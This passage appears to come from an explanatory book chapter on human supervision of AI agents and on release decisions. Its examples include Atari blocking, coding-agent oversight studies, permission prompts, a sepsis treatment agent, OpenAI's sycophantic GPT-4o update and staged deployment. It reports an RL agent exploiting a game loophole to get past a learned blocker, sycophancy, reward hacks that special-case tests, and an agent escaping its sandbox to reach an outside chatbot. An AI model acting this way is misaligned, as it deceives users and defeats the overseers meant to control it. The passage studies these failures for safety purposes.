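4. After about four and a half hours, a second neural network, the *blocker*, learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little.
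5. The person leaves, the game returns to full speed, and the blocker checks every action from then on.

Losing a life in a video game usually doesn't matter, so the researchers chose certain events to treat as catastrophic. They picked events that a supervisor could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. Two of the researchers acted as supervisors.

| Game | Event to prevent | Result with blocking |
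|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | It never happened |
| Space Invaders | The ship shoots its own barriers | It never happened |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without supervision |

Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 of these events in each game.

Heavily penalising catastrophic actions without blocking them greatly reduced catastrophes but never eliminated them. In Pong, the researchers traced the remaining catastrophes to forgetting, in which further training overwrites what an agent has learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying, from one in a billion to as much as 30%. When they stopped its learning and made it always choose its most probable action, it attempted no catastrophes. A good record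 is therefore a weak reason to stop supervising an agent that is still learning.

### Dying for points

In the video game Road Runner, the player is a bird that runs from a coyote and earns points for eating seed. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. Agents learn to exploit this loophole by dying on purpose. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that better play would eventually score more, so poor training and the reward both contribute to the behaviour.

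An early version of the blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another form. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker failed to prevent this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. The retrained version reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. The remaining rate, one death per 10,000 frames, would still mean 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

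The agent got past the blocker without needing to understand it, because it tried many actions partly at random and training reinforced those that got through and scored well. Training on people's approval similarly reinforces behaviour that raters approve by mistake. A team that uses a learned blocker therefore has to keep checking it, especially when the agent's score suddenly rises.

Blocking also works better when the misbehaviour is a single event that a supervisor can see coming, as each catastrophe in these games was. In CoastRunners, every turn the boat made was an ordinary move, so a supervisor who judged one action at a time could have approved them all.

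### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time with the formula

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

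This took little time because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents may need 100 million frames to find all the ledges they could fall from, the researchers estimated that it would take a year or more.

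Supervision therefore takes more work per mistake as the agent improves, just as a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms when hacks are rare. To reduce this work, supervisors can collect examples early, from an agent that explores aggressively. They can also have a program call them only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, but this works only if the program never misses such a situation.

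*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several methods from robotics for timing interventions and using them to train the agent. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take control, while ThriftyDAgger bases this decision on how unfamiliar and risky the situation is. RLIF gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person steps in, so the agent can learn even if the person's correction is clumsy. However, the agent could also learn to misbehave where the supervisor tends not to notice. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, though a person can still take over in an emergency.

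### What developers do in practice

People who use language-model agents rarely watch them continuously. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in mid-2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Most were experienced programmers, and 16 used coding agents several times a week.

The developers supervised agents in four ways. Before assigning a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then worked out a plan with the agent, sometimes writing the most important piece of code themselves. They rarely monitored the agent as it ran. Afterwards, they reviewed the result, which was the form of supervision they discussed most.

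Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that monitoring was rare because the developers divided their work into small tasks that the agents finished quickly. Intervening also had limited value. One developer found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the result was also difficult. The developers had not written the code, so even a small change, such as a new font size, could take a long time. Each time the agent fixed something, they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed other parts. They used four shortcuts to cope. The last column of the table adds how a reward hack could get past each one.

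| Shortcut | How a reward hack could get past it |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work | The agent writes a sensible plan, then special-cases the tests |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Training may have rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means |
| Skim the summary and the list of changes | The summary leaves out the few lines that matter |
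| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer does not know what an honest solution looks like |

These shortcuts are reasonable when the agent makes only ordinary mistakes, because tests catch many of those. They are much less reliable for an agent whose reward was based on the same kind of evidence. One developer argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. The tests would then have to capture everything the user wants, and writing such tests is as hard as writing a perfect reward.

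Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is a sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. One developer, who had known the programming language Go for less than a month, shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The interviews cannot show how often such judgements are wrong, because nobody checked the code independently.

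### Programmers and planted defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Looks Fine to Me*, using defects they had planted. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or after the system had done well several times. Some did this deliberately, but others noticed only afterwards. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

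In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's first version was correct for two of them. For another two, it had a defect that made the required checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. For the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

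One function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds. The defective version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would, because the function would return 50 instead of zero. Participants could also read or edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. Most of the failures happened even though people had done some checking:

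| What happened | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

The largest group appeared to supervise the agent, but nothing they did could have exposed the defect. This group includes people who asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to check. A manager who counted tests and questions would have rated many people in this group as careful.

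People's confidence was also a weak indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. Some explanations of game-playing agents produce similar overconfidence.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. People also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into fixing it. They spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.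 Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. The six beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. The type of defect mattered even more. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The overall figure of 39% would therefore have been quite different with other defects.

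### How long does a warning last?

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed. On the next three, they resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before (91% and 92%), but they recognised the defect from those checks more often. One participant, who had expected to do well on all of the first three tasks, began to suspect a trap after learning that one solution had failed. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

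Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. They suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success may be enough to undo this.

The evidence for this is thin. The 9% comes from only six people, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). People resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not the visible failure in that set of three tasks had already happened. If the effect of a warning had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40% instead of falling to 9%. A correct task might make people less careful than they were to begin with, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

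### Clearer records of the agent's actions

A supervisor who leaves an agent running and returns later has to work out what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this at Microsoft with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Its *action trace* lists the plan, each action and the reasons for it, alongside screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

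In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many checked only the final result.

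The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

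In the third study, the researchers added a specification to the trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
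| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The detailed results imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them find more errors. Their accuracy was higher with it only because they rejected no correct answers, compared with two when using the ordinary trace.

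The other differences are also uncertain because so few people took part. The time taken fell by about 40 seconds, but the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a slight increase. The rise in confidence is better supported, though its 95% interval only just excludes no effect.

The design may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. Reviewers could spot false reports of success more easily if the ticks came from an independent check, such as a search of the website or a test the agent has not seen.

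The lists of assumptions seem more promising. They drew attention to choices that can be easy to miss when the agent's process looks plausible, such as which price it used, and participants in the second study used them to find errors. But a list can include only the assumptions that a person or program has recognised.

### Asking permission for each command

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

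A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 3% of commands were harmful and users refused exactly those, they would approve 97% and make no mistakes. A better test is to plant harmful commands and see how many people refuse them. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

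Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other requests. This difference fits *vigilance loss*, in which people notice fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. Almost every request is harmless, so approving becomes a habit. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the start.

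The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than engineers working on a live system. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. The rate in ordinary work could be well above or below 13.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. This is a large advantage, but the 89% measures only recall, so a team also needs to know how often the classifier blocks harmless commands.

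Refusing dangerous commands is also a different task from catching reward hacks. An agent that special-cases three tests edits a file it has permission to edit and runs tests it is supposed to run. A user could review each action carefully and find no reason to refuse it.

### Defects that did not come from the reward

None of these studies of language-model agents shows that a reward caused the defects. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects in their study, and those in Anthropic's tester study were also planted. The Microsoft agent's errors were not planted, but the researchers did not trace them to its training. The agent may have guessed the price of a child's ticket because some reward had encouraged guessing, or it may simply have made a mistake.

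Defects caused by a reward could be easier or harder to notice than other defects. A function that contains the expected answers to three tests looks odd to anyone who opens the file, whereas a single wrong comparison sign does not. But training on people's approval favours the mistakes that people miss. The 39% and 13.6% are therefore not estimates of the share of reward hacks that supervisors would catch. The studies are more informative about how supervisors fail, because supervisors who rely on passing checks and a reasonable-looking process could miss reward hacks too.

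### Fewer interruptions, or more effort?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of current agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce more text than users can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so users stop reading. As the agent takes over more of the work, users also lose practice and no longer know what is going on. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because people have to step in only when something unusual happens, and by then they are least prepared to deal with it.

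Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could feed back into training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who approves a confident summary teaches the next model to write more summaries like it. Unlike paid raters, these users may not know that their judgements affect training.

Anthropic's experiment directly supports the argument about tired users. The claim that using agents erodes skill is less certain. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early research on writing essays with AI. In the study of planted defects, people who often used agents did not find fewer defects. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the study was small and did not follow anyone over time.

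Others would respond to the same fatigue by interrupting people less instead. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people think about a decision when it seems worth their time. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake, and approving a plan does not catch errors in how the agent carries it out. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

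Experienced users seem to move in this direction by themselves. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. They may have learned when to pay attention, or an agent working alone for longer may give them more to interrupt.

Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to ask less often, by setting clear limits on what an agent may do alone and grouping related changes into one review. The two positions differ on how to use the attention this saves. Mitchell and colleagues would have supervisors write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, switch tasks and regularly do the work without AI. These measures take time, and the paper acknowledges early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. It does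 not test the combination, so the benefit for supervising agents is still a prediction.

One of their proposals, which would at least measure the problem, is for a company to plant known errors, called *canaries*, in an agent's work and record how many its supervisors catch. The company would need about 100 canaries at each stage for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 17% and 5%, so this works better for a team than for one person. Promptly telling supervisors which canaries they missed might also make them more careful, as getting results after three tasks seemed to do for the programmers. Supervisors could still learn to look only for the kinds of error the company plants, so the canaries would need to include reward hacks and change often.

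## Deciding whether to trust an agent with consequential decisions

A company can plant errors in an agent's work to measure what share its supervisors catch, but it must still decide whether that share is high enough. The company can release the agent, restrict it to certain users or tasks, or withhold it until it has changed. In medicine, researchers have argued for years over whether the evidence for one agent justified any use. OpenAI made the wrong decision when it had a few days to settle a similar question about a ChatGPT update.

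### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a vein to raise blood pressure. If that is not enough, they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed, and more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

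In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning agent that recommends doses of both treatments. It learned from the records of past patients, since an untrained agent could not safely experiment on new ones. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe its design in a reply to critics:

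- **Data.** The agent learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The team then tested it on eRI, a database of more than 3.3 million patients from many hospitals.
- **Situations.** The program sorts patients into 750 states according to measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and updates the state every four hours.
- **Actions.** In each state, the agent chooses a dose range for fluids and another for vasopressors. It can choose only combinations that doctors used fairly often.
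- **Reward.** The reward depends on whether the patient is still alive after 90 days.

The critics, Jeter and colleagues, thought the agent should also pursue short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials of different blood-pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that doctors who try to make "the numbers look good" can harm patients. For example, extra fluid may raise blood pressure now but damage organs later. An agent rewarded for blood pressure could therefore make the same kind of mistake as the boat that was rewarded for hitting targets.

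Survival is much closer to what doctors and patients want. But the reward arrives only once, long after most of the doses, so it is hard to learn which dose made the difference. It also counts survival with ruined kidneys as a complete success. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) proposes a reward that combines the main causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines. This gives the agent more information about each treatment, but it also brings back some of the proxies that the AI Clinician's designers wanted to avoid.

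### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

A reviewer can watch a game-playing agent play, but the AI Clinician's designers had only records of what doctors had done. They therefore used *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Their method, *weighted importance sampling*, gives more weight to records in which the doctors acted as the agent would have.

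Such records can be scarce. Recorded treatments lasted an average of 14.4 steps per patient. If doctors chose the agent's preferred dose 60% of the time, independently at each step, they would have matched the agent's choices throughout a 14-step treatment for only 0.6¹⁴, or about 0.08%, of patients.

The method can also make a dangerous policy look good. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician and found that a policy of never giving any drugs usually scored better than the doctors. The following invented figures show how this can happen:

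| Patients | Number | Treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 300 | No drugs | 15 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 700 | Drugs | 210 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | The doctors' policy | 225 (22.5%) |

Only the 300 mildly ill patients received the treatment that the no-drug policy recommends, so the policy's estimated mortality is 5%, far lower than the 22.5% under the doctors' treatment. But under this policy, many of the severely ill patients would probably die for lack of drugs. Weighting can correct the estimate only if some severely ill patients also went without drugs and the records show how ill they were.

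Komorowski and colleagues agree that the method evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argue that their agent is different because it recommends more vasopressors, on average, than doctors gave. They also note that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. These are good reasons to doubt that the AI Clinician simply learned to withhold drugs. But if an evaluation can rank giving no drugs above ordinary care, a high ranking is still weak evidence that a policy is good.

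The designers also checked their model of how patients respond to treatment. They simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' policy, and the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The match is close, but it tests the model on the doctors' usual choices. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5% of patients had received the treatment the agent chooses, so there was much less evidence about that treatment's effects.

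*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians use the AI Clinician's recommendations, notes that newer sepsis agents also rely on off-policy evaluation, so reliable measures of their performance "remain elusive".

### Showing clinicians the records that matter most

Clinicians cannot check thousands of records, but they can check the few that have the greatest effect on the estimate. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find them. A transition is one step of a record: the patient's state, the treatment and the state that followed. Its influence is the change in the estimate when the program leaves it out, divided by the original estimate:

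influence = |estimate without the transition − original estimate| / |original estimate|

With importance sampling, the program leaves out a patient's whole record instead of one step. Suppose eight patients with equal weight received the agent's preferred treatment throughout, and seven survived. The estimated survival rate is 87.5%. Leaving out one survivor lowers it to 85.7%, an influence of 2%. Leaving out the patient who died raises it to 100%, an influence of 14%. If the team's threshold is 5%, the clinicians need to read only the record of the patient who died.

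They then judge whether the record is representative, that is, whether this treatment would usually lead to this result in such a patient. If the family had asked the doctors to stop treatment, for instance, the death is weak evidence about the doses. The team can then declare the whole evaluation unreliable, repeat it without the record, or limit its conclusions to patients whose estimates do not depend on that record.

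The team can sometimes tell without a clinician that the data cannot support an evaluation of the policy. This happens when an influential transition leads to a state in which no similar patient received the treatment the agent would choose next. The team can use this gap to decide what data to collect.

Gottesman and colleagues tried the method with practising clinicians on records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, but not on the AI Clinician itself. They caution that a lack of influential records does not prove that an evaluation is sound. If doctors throughout a hospital give more drugs to patients who look ill in ways the records don't capture, the bias is spread over thousands of records, so none stands out. Removing records also lets a team improve its own results. One safeguard would be to hide from the clinicians whether removing a record would raise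 or lower the agent's score.

### Testing for unsafe advice

A team can also look for specific dangers. Festor and colleagues defined hazardous treatment decisions in advance, such as giving too little support to a patient with very low blood pressure, and compared how often the AI Clinician and human doctors made them. They then added penalties for these decisions to the reward and retrained the agent. This method does not require estimating how long patients would have lived, but it covers only hazards that someone has thought of.

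Members of the same group later tested whether doctors would act as a safeguard. In a simulated intensive-care unit, doctors rejected deliberately unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones. This is encouraging, but a planted recommendation may be easier to recognise as unsafe than a subtle mistake by a real agent.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined both an AI system's advice and how doctors used it. The system compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends whichever of 12 treatments has the lowest estimated mortality, without using reinforcement learning. Reviewers still face the same problem as with a reinforcement-learning agent, because the researchers evaluated this system, too, with weighted importance sampling.

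On 6,928 patients it had not seen in training, the system scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors on a scale combining survival and changes in severity of illness (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). But for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors. That difference could be due to chance, but the system's score relative to the doctors' was significantly lower for these patients than for the others. A team that looked only at the average might have released the system for these patients without noticing its weaker results.

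The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians written cases chosen for their complexity. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice and decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Does not apply |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
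| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendations themselves. When the advice was poor, many chose a slightly different, better treatment. A few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

No kind of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over having none. Physicians chose the exact recommended treatment 27% of the time after seeing it, compared with 8% without advice, and they were not significantly better at resisting poor recommendations. Success was measured by the experts' opinion, and nobody treated a real patient.

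These results support further trials rather than routine use. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients as a medical device. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues reported that AI systems for these decisions still faced steep barriers to use in practice, where it was unclear whether they would improve doctors' decisions.

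### The update that users liked

OpenAI had much more direct evidence about its update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because people could talk to the updated model before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

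A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, so the new signal seemed useful, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (flattery and excessive agreement). Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. Besides flattering users, the combined model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

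Before the release, OpenAI had mixed evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations between the model and expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | The release process had none |

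OpenAI decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

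The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had entered the reward. The testers' opinion was more independent because they compared the model with OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the testers. With hindsight this seems right, but the testers' warning was vague. None had explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If a company cancelled every release that felt slightly wrong to someone, it might release very little.

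When testers raise a vague objection, the team could instead delay the release while someone turns the objection into a test. Here, the team could have asked the model to assess the same plan twice, once for a user who loved it and once for a user who doubted it. If the model agreed with both users in most such pairs, the team would have had a measure of what worried the testers to weigh against the user ratings. This might have taken a day or two, a short delay for an update to a product that already worked.

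OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trial looks good. It had mostly used its existing tests for deception and made-up facts to track progress, not to block releases. It also added tests for sycophancy to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

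### Criteria and the authority to refuse

Both cases are easier to judge if the team writes down its criteria before seeing the results. Otherwise, people who want to release an agent can decide afterwards that its worst result doesn't matter. For a sepsis system, the criteria might be that it does at least as well as doctors in every important group of patients, and that it makes no recommendation from a list of hazardous ones in 3,000 test cases. If it made none, the 3/n rule would put the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of such recommendations at about one in a thousand.

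Sivaraman and colleagues' system would not meet the requirement for complex cases, because its results there did not rule out that it did worse than the doctors. The team could restrict it to simpler cases, but doctors already have well-established guidelines for those, so it might add little. The best decision may then be not to release the system until it improves, even though its average result is good.

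OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds in advance for dangerous capabilities. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

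Such a threshold makes a dangerous ability harder to ignore, though "sufficiently" still leaves room for judgement. It also measures what a model can do, whereas the fault in GPT-4o was in what the model tended to do, so a release procedure needs criteria for both abilities and tendencies.

Reviewers also need the authority to apply safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. One argument for this arrangement is that leaders are accountable for the whole company and can weigh costs that safety reviewers do not see. But leaders are also under the most pressure to release. A compromise would let reviewers block a release temporarily and require anyone who overrules them to give the board written reasons.

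Outside reviewers have less to lose by objecting, but they need enough access to spot problems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

### Silent trials

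In a *silent trial*, an agent receives data on current cases and records its recommendations, but the decision-makers do not see them. A hospital could run a sepsis agent this way for months without changing anyone's treatment. This would test the agent on today's patients and equipment instead of old, carefully prepared records. The difference can be large. In the eRI database, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor.

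Reviewers can concentrate on cases where the agent and human experts disagree. Sivaraman and colleagues' system matched the doctors' decisions about fluids 67.6% of the time, so 1,000 decisions would produce about 324 disagreements. Specialists could compare the two choices in each case without knowing which came from the system. They might find that the system was often right, or that it made the same bad recommendation for every patient with heart failure.

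A silent trial cannot show what would have happened if doctors had followed the agent, because patients receive the treatment their doctors chose. It also doesn't show how doctors would react to the agent's advice. It is therefore best suited to screening out bad agents before a trial in which doctors use their recommendations, which an agent that passes still needs.

Developers of language-model agents can do something similar with past work. Before staff use a new model on real tasks, OpenAI recreates records from its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the model tends to behave. After a long-running model misbehaved in the staff trial, the company also replayed situations in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the new controls caught far more of these actions, although the replays covered only known failures.

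### Limited release

OpenAI set out its current approach to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
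|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | The model's alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without an internet connection. Staff who later use a model for ordinary work may give it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. Even a release to a few hundred employees can therefore be dangerous, because an agent could damage the systems the company uses to build and supervise its models.

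Before a public release, the company reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. Both steps could catch misbehaviour that the original tests missed, but only if the monitors or testers recognise it. The GPT-4o update was first released to a small group of users in a trial. The trial failed as a safeguard because the company measured whether those users liked the model and did not check whether it was flattering them.

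The rules allow OpenAI to stop training or postpone a release if the evidence for safety is insufficient. Ideally, the company wants that evidence to be a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer would then have to demonstrate safety, and a lack of bad test results would not be enough. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries will be difficult.

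### Stopping an agent and going back

A team that releases an agent needs a way to withdraw it. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it still had a working copy, and it could reduce the harm in the meantime by changing the model's instructions. But users had the faulty version for several days, and restoring the old one could not undo any impulsive decisions the faulty one had encouraged.

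Supervisors may need to stop an agent faster if it acts on other systems. OpenAI's research systems now include a "Control Room" that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not researchers have built a stop function into their own programs. If the Control Room fails, output from frontier models also stops.

Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training task found a flaw in its isolated environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work was halted two and a half hours after that. Cutting the technical delay to 35 seconds would make little difference if the reviewer still needed hours to decide. A team can shorten that time by agreeing beforehand which alerts justify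 an immediate halt. OpenAI now halts a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

A hospital can switch off a sepsis agent at once, but doctors who have relied on it for years may be out of practice. It would help if they regularly made decisions without the agent, which would also provide a fresh comparison between their decisions and the agent's.

### What European law will require

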